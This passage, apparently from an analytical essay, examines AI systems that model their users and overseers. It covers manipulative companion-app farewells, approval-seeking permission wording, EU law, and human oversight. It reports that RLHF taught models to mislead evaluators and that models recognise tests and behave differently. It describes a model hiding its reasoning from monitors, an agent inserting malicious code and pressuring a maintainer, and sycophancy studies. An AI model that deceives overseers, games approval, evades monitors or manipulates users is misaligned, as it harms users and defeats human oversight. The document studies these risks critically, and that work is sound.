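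To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, which used a blander neutral reply, 1,137 other people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

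| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to tell | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

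People sent nearly 16 times as many messages after the hint at something unsaid as after the neutral farewell, and they stayed about 80 seconds longer. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger explained part of the increase in messages across all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

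Some of this increase may be due to politeness, because the neutral farewell closed the conversation while the other replies invited a response. A comparison with a harmless question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening, would have shown how much of the increase came from manipulation. The participants were also in a paid study and had no existing relationship with their conversation partner.

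The experiment supports the third premise only in part. It shows that a well-chosen line at the right moment can keep people in a conversation they have said they want to leave. But everyone in a group received the same line, so the effect required no understanding of the individual. The hint worked as well after five minutes as after 15. An app that learned which line works on which user could probably do better, but this study did not test one.

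The table also shows why companies may not correct the problem themselves. The hint kept people longest without making them significantly more likely to want to leave the app, while pleading and grabbing put people off. A company that tracked only usage and cancellations would therefore keep the hint.

Longer relationships may give an app more that it can use to influence a user. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted publicly about their experiences, so the study can't show how common this behavior is. There is also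 evidence that companions are not uniquely addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

### An assistant that asks for permission

AI agents that act on someone's computer often have to ask before doing anything important. If a developer trains an agent to complete tasks, and it can't complete them without approval, training favours whatever wording gets approved, even though nobody has told the agent to mislead anyone. Users would approve "Shall I tidy your inbox?" more often than "Shall I permanently delete 4,000 emails?"

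In this case, the user does not understand the act itself. They authorised tidying, which does not include deletion, whereas the poker player could at least see the size of each bet.

An invented example shows how wording affects the value of her approval. Suppose she receives 200 requests, 100 for things she would endorse if she thought them through and 100 for things she would not. With plain wording, she approves 90 of the good requests and 20 of the bad ones. With the wording that training has favoured, she approves 98 of the good requests and 70 of the bad ones.

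| Wording | Approvals out of 200 | Share of approvals she would endorse |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 110 | 82% |
| Favoured by training | 168 | 58% |

Her approval rate has risen from 55 to 84 per cent, but each approval is now much weaker evidence of what she wants. A developer could easily misread the rise as a sign that she is happier with the assistant. A better measure would be how often she reverses or regrets an action after seeing what it did.

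One remedy is to replace the wording chosen by the system being rewarded with a fixed form that states the action, the number of items affected, the cost and whether she can undo it. This would also remove helpful tailoring, and she might stop reading a form she sees 30 times a day, so it makes sense to reserve such forms for costly or irreversible actions.

### What the law covers

The law has long recognised that a person can consent and still be wronged. In English contract law, and in systems derived from it, a court can set aside an agreement for *undue influence* if one party obtained it by abusing the other's trust or dependence. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client, courts presume that the stronger party had influence. If the transaction also calls for an explanation, that party must show that the other decided freely, for instance after taking independent advice. The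 doctrine fits an AI companion that has become someone's closest confidant better than a shop's AI assistant. But it helps only people who go to court, and few would do so over $70.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bears mainly on people's agreement to be modelled. Where a company relies on consent to process personal data, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it at any time. Recital 43 adds that consent should not count where a clear imbalance between the two sides makes it unlikely to have been freely given. Its main example is a public authority, whose power over people does not depend on understanding them. A court might extend the idea to a company that can predict its users' weak moments, but the recital does not mention such a case. The GDPR also recognises other grounds for processing data, as Pistilli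 and Trevelin note, so a company may not need consent.

Article 5 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Neither ban makes an exception for users who have consented. Both have applied since February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

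The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describe cases similar to two of those above. They cover systems that tailor persuasive messages to an individual's personal data or vulnerabilities, and they give the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with possible harms such as suicidal behaviour. They also state that manipulation need not be intentional, because a system may learn it when manipulative behaviour earns good feedback in training. On that reading, the developer of the permission-seeking assistant could not avoid the ban just by pointing out that nobody designed the misleading wording.

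The requirement of significant harm excludes most of what this section has described. Eighty more seconds of chat or a regretted $70 subscription would probably not qualify as significant harm, unless the effects built up over time or the user was especially vulnerable. It is also unclear whether loneliness counts as "a specific social situation". The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, since fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

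EU consumer law has a lower threshold. It prohibits unfair practices that are likely to cause an average consumer to make a purchasing decision she would not otherwise have made. But the average consumer is a poor standard for judging an offer timed for when a particular person is most vulnerable. The Commission accepts that, under the AI Act, authorities may have to consider the specific individual when the manipulation is highly tailored.

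### What consent can still do

Consent works best when people give it before the system can influence them. On a calm afternoon, the user of the companion app could decide that the app may not offer her anything after ten at night or sell her more than a month at a time. The app may understand her far better than she understands it, but she can understand these two limits completely. The limits protect her only if she can't lift them at one in the morning, so any change should take effect the next day.

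A user's refusal also remains better evidence of her wishes than her acceptance. If a system has chosen the best moment and wording it can find and she still says no, that is strong evidence that she doesn't want what it is offering. A system that asks again the next evening ignores the most reliable information it has about her wishes. A rule that a refusal stands for some months would do little harm to honest sellers.

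A right to cancel a purchase gives the buyer a second decision at a time the seller did not choose. If she would accept the subscription on only one evening in 20, she will probably cancel when she looks at it again the following week. The right works less well if she has to cancel by telling the companion, which can plead with her.

According to Faden and Beauchamp, one set of consent rules is better than another, other things being equal, if it produces more genuine authorisations, rejects fewer genuine ones and lets through fewer that are not genuine. A waiting period for a $70 subscription does well by this standard, but the same waiting period for every email an assistant sends would block thousands of emails that the user really wanted to send.

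People need protection beyond consent when they cannot know what they are agreeing to or cannot reverse it. No consent wording would have let Target's customers foresee that their shopping would reveal a pregnancy, so a limit on drawing or using such conclusions would have protected them better than another consent box. Before an AI assistant permanently deletes records or moves someone's pension, a person or program that does not benefit from approval should ask for consent.

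## Human oversight of systems that model their overseers

Suppose the retailer asks Dana, an employee, to supervise the shop's assistant. She reads some of its chats each day, corrects bad advice about warranties and can switch the assistant off. This is an example of *human oversight*, a person's ability to understand and check what an AI system does, and to stop or correct it where needed. Companies and lawmakers rely on human oversight to protect people who can't protect themselves. But an assistant that can predict what customers will do may also be able to predict what Dana will do.

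### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risks only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does or what results from it. A broken stop button doesn't count.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
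- *Self-control*: she can decide on that action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars through months of uneventful shifts may be unable to keep her mind on the job.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk. Dana might not, if she earned a commission on warranties.

Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits this view. People overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash when they had no meaningful choice about what to do.

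*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the knowledge condition into having the right cues, noticing them and interpreting them correctly. Dana could lack a cue because the retailer's software hides the customer's side of a chat, miss one by skimming past a false claim, or misinterpret one by taking a confident tone for expertise. The paper describes monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the overseer gathers evidence until she has enough to step in. If Dana steps in on weaker evidence, she will catch more bad advice but also interrupt more good conversations.

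The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act makes similar demands. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The article covers overseers' knowledge and power in some detail but not their motives.

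Article 14 does not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A shop's chat assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the retailer would be overseeing it voluntarily.

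### How prediction could defeat oversight

An AI system that models its overseer threatens her knowledge more than her power. Dana's off switch works however well the assistant predicts her, but she has to know when to use it. The argument runs as follows:

1. An overseer prevents harm only if she anticipates bad conduct or detects it in time.
2. A system that predicts her well can predict what she will check and what she will approve.
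3. Such a system can win her approval for bad work as well as good.
4. Her approval is therefore weak evidence that the work is good.

Something has to connect the second step to the third, such as intent or training. Intent here means only that the system represents Dana's checks and chooses its behavior to pass them. If the connection comes from training, as with the assistant that learned which wording gets its requests approved, the system doesn't need to represent any overseer.

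Dana can do something about one half of the second premise. If she picks chats at random, the assistant can't predict which ones she will read. Suppose it gives bad advice in 60 chats and she reads 5 per cent of all chats. The chance that at least one of the 60 is in her sample is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

But if she approves 65 per cent of the bad advice she reads, and her mistakes are independent, her chance of catching any of it falls to

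1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.35)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.65

Random checks hide from an AI system where its overseer will look, but they don't change what the overseer finds convincing. They also do little to prevent a single irreversible act.

### Training on approval

The 65 per cent figure comes from an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Developers train one model to imitate those judgements, then train the chatbot to get high scores from it.

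Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged output from before and after this training without being told which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

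The researchers used two reward signals for the questions. One imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgements to do the same for programs. Instead, they observed that the students typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, and rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

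| Task and reward signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, so people were mostly approving more of the wrong answers. In the first row, their skill fell from 0.14 to −0.17, which is worse than chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

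These figures also limit how strongly an approval can indicate that an answer is right. Even if people approved every right answer, an approval could multiply the odds that an answer was right by at most 1 divided by the share of wrong answers they approved. In the first row, that limit fell from about 2.4 before training to 1.5 afterwards. If an answer was equally likely to be right or wrong, approval could have raised the chance that it was right to at most 71 per cent before training and 61 per cent afterwards.

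Nobody told the models to mislead anyone. The programming task shows most clearly how a system can learn to pass an overseer's checks without modelling the overseer, because the researchers built the reward from those checks. This also makes it weaker evidence about ordinary training than the question-answering task, since a developer who had more thorough tests would presumably use them.

Both models were small and are now very old. Three minutes is also a short time to check an argument about a long passage. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers, so the questions were within human ability. More time might restore much of an overseer's accuracy, but it would reduce the savings that make people want to use an AI system.

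Article 14 treats excessive reliance as a human tendency that overseers should watch for in themselves. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that training the AI system can also increase this reliance by changing what the overseer sees.

Later work found that bad habits learned in training can spread, and that further training may remove them only in the situations people check. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had built for research. They trained it first on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then on coding tasks of the kind developers use for their products. The model began to cheat on many of these tasks and to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. Safety training with human feedback then produced good behaviour in chat-like tests,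 so an overseer who sampled only chats would have seen little wrong, but the model continued to misbehave when it did coding work on its own.

### Recognising a test

The version of the argument that depends on intent requires only that a system recognise when someone is checking it and behave differently then. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run.

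A single run can't show how common such a rise is. Recognising a test is also not misconduct, since the model may still behave just as it would anywhere else. In some experiments, models changed their behaviour when they had cues that someone was watching. Brunnermeier concludes that this can happen under conditions designed to bring it out, but that the experiments don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. But if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, passing the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real work.

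A system that tries to get round people may also misjudge them. Brunnermeier describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents with internet access and reduced safeguards took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and pressured the project's maintainer, who refused. The maintainer had the power to reject the code and evidently knew enough to do so without any special insight into the model.

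### Reading what the model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this *chain of thought* for signs of misconduct, because they can read a plan written in English directly. The method works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

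OpenAI has since reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). The company's technical documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines *monitorability* as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Astra includes less of this information than Sol and has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded.

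OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, Astra's less revealing reasoning would also have reduced their number. Evidence from actions, such as which files a model changed, doesn't have this problem.

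Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside safety experts worried less about monitoring Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

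### Reading what the model does not write

Human employees also learn what their managers check, and companies still manage to supervise them. Overseers of an AI system can also copy and rerun the model, and examine and change its internal state, which no manager can do with an employee. However, a manager can interpret the evidence from an audit of an employee, while a record of a network's activity is mostly numbers. *Interpretability* research tries to explain how that activity produces the network's behaviour, and so addresses Brunnermeier's objection that an opaque decision rule undermines monitoring.

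Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed a method that turns some of those numbers into words. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h, for each position in the text. The method estimates how a small change in h would affect the final layer at that position and later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 varied prompts to give a table of numbers, J, for each layer:

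J = average of (change in final layer / change in h)

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W converts the model's final layer into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are those that h generally makes the model likely to say, now or later. Averaging matters because a pattern might lead to a certain word in one text by coincidence. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table like J.

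In one demonstration, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". In another, they asked the model to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model reported that it had thought of rugby. So the patterns affect what the model reports.

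The researchers then used the lens on a well-known safety test in which Claude plays an assistant with access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down that day. Before Claude wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Claude did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

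When the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", Claude identified the test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7 per cent. The 180 unaltered runs, which included no blackmail, would have suggested a rate of at most about 1.7 per cent if they had been independent. Claude still refused in most of the altered runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test. The removal may also have disturbed other parts of its reasoning, and customers do not use the altered model.

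The experiment still improved a prediction in the way Brunnermeier's definition of understanding requires. The model's clean record came from one set of conditions. Changing the model's internal state showed that its behaviour depended on whether it recognised the test, which no number of identical reruns would have revealed.

### How far this helps to predict behaviour

The lens is less useful for predicting what a model will do next. The word "fake" appeared when Claude recognised an invented scenario and when another model correctly identified search results as fabricated. It also appeared when a model that had failed to find a bug decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. An overseer who saw only that word would not know whether the model was planning a deception or had detected one.

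A reading can also appear before the behaviour it seems to reveal. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to successive versions of MacDiarmid and colleagues' cheating model, using 40 ordinary coding requests. The lens almost never showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a comparison model, but often showed them in the cheating one. It also often showed them in an earlier version that had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet practised it. There, the lens may have picked up the content of those documents rather than what the model would do.

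Detection methods that work on models researchers have deliberately corrupted may not work on ordinary ones. Wen and colleagues tested an earlier method that had identified planted flaws almost perfectly, and found it did no better than chance on misleading answers that ordinary training had produced. Some evidence for the lens comes from ordinary models, including the one that invented a bug, but these are selected cases and don't show how often the lens would miss misconduct or raise a false alarm.

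False alarms matter because serious misconduct is probably rare. Suppose one chat in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful chats and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged chats would then be harmful. Dana would soon get used to dismissing flags and stop paying attention to them, even though the monitor was working as designed.

The lens also cannot show the many ideas that have no single word, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. More importantly, models use these patterns for only part of what they do, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. When researchers suppressed the patterns, Claude could still write fluently and recall simple facts, but it had trouble with tasks that required several steps of silent reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misconduct might likewise bypass the patterns, and they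 do not claim that monitoring them is enough.

The lens is therefore better suited to catching a system that works out how to deceive its overseer than one that has picked up a misleading habit because people kept approving it. A more direct remedy for the habit is to check whether approved answers are correct. A developer could give a sample of them to people with more time and better sources, record how many were wrong, and stop rewarding whatever misled the first judges.

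Once a developer has calculated J, reading a model's internal state takes one multiplication per layer, far less computation than tracing a single answer neuron by neuron. A developer could therefore scan every conversation and send the most suspicious to people or other AI systems for review. But Dana can't do this herself if the retailer rents its assistant from another company and sees only the chats. She would need that company to run the checks and tell her the results.

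## Showing or limiting what each side knows of the other

Customers cannot see what the assistant has inferred about them unless its developer shows them. A developer could let customers view and correct these inferences, or restrict what the assistant infers, stores and uses. It could also leave the inferences alone and make the assistant easier to predict.

### A dashboard for the user model

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues built their classifiers of age, gender, education and socioeconomic status into TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that displays the running estimates to the user. Let h be the list of numbers the model holds at a given point in the conversation. A linear classifier for "older adult" has its own list of weights, w, and a constant, b:

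estimate for "older adult" = σ(w · h + b)

The term w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The estimates change as the person types. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, reports that even "Hi, how are you?" might shift the age estimate from child to adolescent or adult, and that mentioning a transistor radio might shift it to older adult.

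Users can also override an estimate. The program then pushes the activations in a direction d that it associates with the chosen category,

new h = h + αd

where α sets the strength of the push, and the model writes its reply from the altered numbers. This makes the display easier to check. If changing the setting also changes the reply, the model probably uses the estimated attribute or something close to it. Suppose the washing-machine customer switches her socioeconomic status from "upper" to "lower", asks for a price again and sees $610 become $580. She has learned something about the assistant that would be hard to discover by haggling.

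In a study with 19 people, the estimates were right 78 per cent of the time on average after six turns of conversation. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a panel that always displayed "adult" would probably have been right about most volunteers' age. Seeing the panel raised some people's trust in the chatbot and lowered others'. Some felt uncomfortable or worried about their privacy. Lower trust can be a good result, since someone who finds that a chatbot gives worse answers to people it classifies as poor has good reason to trust it less.

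The dashboard also has drawbacks. It turns a pattern in the activations into an explicit label, such as "lower class", which a company could store. A child could set the age to "adult". The customer's correction would not change the retailer's own records.

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes a hypothetical application called Latent Mirror, which would let people inspect and change what a model represents about their habits, goals and emotions after months or years of use. There are no test results yet.

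### Asking the chatbot

People can also ask a chatbot what it has concluded about them. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 15 Japanese users of paid ChatGPT did this. For each of 18 attributes, the chatbot listed what the person had told it, what it had inferred and how confident it was. Participants then rated each statement from 1 (not correct) to 6 (correct).

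Participants gave a 5 or 6 to 76 per cent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's "facts" and 72 per cent of its inferences. In their view, then, roughly a quarter of the things the chatbot claimed they had told it were at least partly wrong. It declined to infer gender for 6 of the 15 people and place of origin for 7, but it described everyone's personality, including 7 people for whom it could cite no relevant facts.

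Participants gave 73 per cent of those personality descriptions a 5 or 6. This is weak evidence that the descriptions were accurate, because people also accept invented predictions about themselves, and language models did poorly at judging personality from interviews. Showing each participant a stranger's profile as well would have revealed how much of the agreement came from flattering or vague wording. With so few people, one rating can move the figure for an attribute by seven percentage points or more.

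A profile written on request may also differ from the one the system uses, because it is another model output, whereas TalkTuner takes its estimates from the activations that produce the reply. Still, a written profile gives people something to dispute and doesn't require access to the model's internals. It helps only those who think to ask for it. In one of the design fictions by Weisz and colleagues, Brian gives his assistant access to his email, calendar and code, but never asks what it has learned about him.

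### Keeping less

Memory controls let people see, delete or switch off what an assistant stores between conversations. *Data minimisation* requires the company to collect and keep only what it needs for a stated purpose. The retailer needs the customer's address and the date her warranty ends, but not a note that she is "urgent, price-sensitive". If the retailer doesn't keep that note, the assistant can't use it against her when she returns for a dryer, and nobody can steal it.

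Seki points out that the details of how ChatGPT's memory works and how long it retains information are not fully public, so a user who presses "delete" can't be sure what is left.

Even complete deletion would not stop an assistant from drawing conclusions during a conversation, because the model learned in training to infer things about an author from the text. TalkTuner's estimates needed only the current chat. If a customer erases her history and then mentions the flood, she gives the assistant its best clue again, and it can't answer her without processing her words. Deletion does limit how much a system can accumulate about someone and how long it keeps that information.

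Deletion also removes useful information. A deaf customer who has asked never to be given a phone number as a contact would have to repeat the request every time. Corrections are lost too. If Priya persuades the study-group agent that she is sociable but busy, and everything it has stored is then deleted, it may mistake her for a loner again next term.

A ban on certain inferences would address what deletion leaves untouched. It could prohibit a system from drawing a conclusion or only from using it. A ban on drawing conclusions about someone's income would be hard to enforce, because a model may represent income as a by-product of predicting text. Suppressing that representation might leave others that reveal nearly as much, such as those of the person's job and postcode. A ban on use would be easier to test, because an auditor can run the same negotiation many times with and without the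 clue about income and compare the prices. Even this ban would need exceptions, since an assistant that ignored a user's age could give a teenager the wrong dose of a painkiller.

### When memory makes an assistant agree

Remembering people can also make an assistant less willing to disagree with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using about two weeks of real chatbot conversations from each of 38 American students.

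The researchers gave five models ten stories of everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The stories came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no background, with a student's earlier chats, or with a short memory profile based on those chats.

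| Model | Sycophantic replies, no background | Change with earlier chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

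For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it summarised, which suggests that more information about the user was not the main cause. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information. Unrelated conversations also raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini, so some of the increase in the middle column may come simply from having a long text before the question.

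*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a particular invented user. Agreement counted as a failure only when the message called for correction or at least some resistance. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised the failure rate by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference, so the increase came from the match between profile and message.

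The users were synthetic and the messages were designed to elicit failures, so neither the 7 points nor the failure rates show how often this happens in ordinary use. *OP-Bench* (2026) provides some further support, finding that assistants used more deferential and agreeable wording once they could access memories of the user. But the results for GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus show that an assistant can have a profile of someone without becoming much more sycophantic.

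Switching memory off would not remove the problem. Even without a user profile, the models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment failed on 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent from those who seemed open to it. The information about the user in the message alone was enough to affect whether the models objected.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding profiles from the model when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. For example, an assistant could use a customer's stored address to book a plumber. If she asks whether it is safe to fix the leak herself, it would answer without access to a note that she is proud of her home repairs. This would keep more of memory's benefits than deleting the profile would. Such tasks are hard to recognise in advance, because people who need correcting often don't ask for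 it.

### Publishing how the AI should behave

People can learn about some AI systems from documents their developers publish. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave, and Anthropic uses a constitution to shape Claude's character and values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, points out that such documents let people compare what a model does with what its developer intended. A user who gets an odd refusal can find out whether it was probably a policy or a mistake. But the book calls the effort developers put into making models follow these documents "a major unknown".

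Nobody appears to have tested whether reading one of these specifications helps people predict a model's answers. The closest evidence is from *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026), in which people predicted the behaviour of various algorithms. They were right 85 per cent of the time when three conditions held: the algorithm relied on a concept they already had, that concept formed a single idea, and the algorithm applied it much as they would. They were right 54 per cent of the time when at least one condition failed.

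A specification for a general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to meet the second condition as a whole, since it has to cover everything from medical advice to fiction, but single rules within it might. Hong and Roth's volunteers also predicted GPT-4 well when its explanation stated a rule they could apply to the next question. A short page on what the assistant will do with a customer's complaint could therefore help her more than the full document.

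Even a clear rule helps people predict a model only if the model follows it. Suppose people predict a model correctly 60 per cent of the time unaided, and a reader applies the published rule perfectly. She will be right 90 per cent of the time if the model follows the rule in 90 per cent of cases, but only 50 per cent of the time if it follows the rule in half of them, which is worse than before, and she will probably be more confident. The retailer can also add private instructions, such as the $560 minimum, that no document from the model's developer would reveal.

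### Stable conduct and notice of changes

People would find an AI system easier to predict if it behaved similarly in different settings. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) provides some evidence. In the study, 246 people read a chatbot's instructions, rated how strongly it would express six traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, and rated it again after a ten-minute chat. The researchers compared these ratings with scores they had calculated from the model's activations.

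In the first session, before anyone had seen the scores, ratings made after the chat were less accurate for a chatbot told to be bold and play any character than for a standard assistant, with average errors of 0.69 and 0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1. The difference is small but fits the idea that flexible characters are harder to read. The case for requiring chatbots to be steady is stronger for assistants that handle money or health, because the same requirement would spoil chatbots that people use for fiction and games.

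Developers could easily tell customers when the version changes, but customers would learn almost nothing from a new version number. A useful notice would describe a change in behaviour, such as the assistant now refusing returns it used to accept. Developers could find such changes by running old conversations through the new version. They would have to announce only the important ones, because people who receive notices every week will stop reading them.

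### Trust without understanding

Disclosure might make people trust a system more without helping them understand it. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), an earlier study by Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot. About half then saw a chart of the chatbot's likely traits, calculated from its activations.

After chatting, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others. They found the chart very helpful and wanted to use it again. But they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, and they didn't revise their instructions more often. The chart was also unreliable on the chatbot's tendency to make things up, which should affect trust. In the researchers' checks, the intended level of that trait explained only 34 per cent of the variation in its scores,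 compared with 90 per cent for the best-measured trait.

This supports the objection less than it seems to. The increase in trust during the chat did not differ significantly between the groups, so part of the gap may have existed from the start. The researchers also tested how accurately people predicted the chatbot's traits only before anyone saw the chart, so the study can't show whether the chart improved their understanding.

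The 2026 study measured this more directly. In a second session, some participants saw a chart based on the chatbot's instructions, others saw one that updated after every message, and a control group saw neither. Both charts modestly reduced the error in people's ratings (Cohen's d = 0.36), and the updating chart reduced it more. During the study, the control group became more confident that it could predict the chatbot, but the participants who saw charts did not. This suggests that disclosure can limit people's confidence as well as increase it.

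But the researchers scored accuracy against the same internal measurements that the charts displayed, so people may have done better partly by remembering the chart. One participant ignored the chart and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy because its replies seemed "very kind and empathetic". Its internal empathy score had been negative on every turn, so Karny and colleagues counted this as a large error. But if the replies really were kind, the participant had correctly described behaviour that the chart misrepresented. Researchers could test accuracy more fairly by asking people to predict what the chatbot will write next and comparing their predictions with what it writes.

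## Duties of professionals who understand their clients better than the reverse

A man in psychotherapy may tell his therapist about his debts, his marriage and the year he stopped speaking to his father, while learning little about her beyond her qualifications. Nobody expects her to reveal as much in return, because he is paying for her insight into him. The rules of psychotherapy, medicine and law allow this imbalance but restrict what professionals may do with what they know about their clients.

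### What the codes restrict

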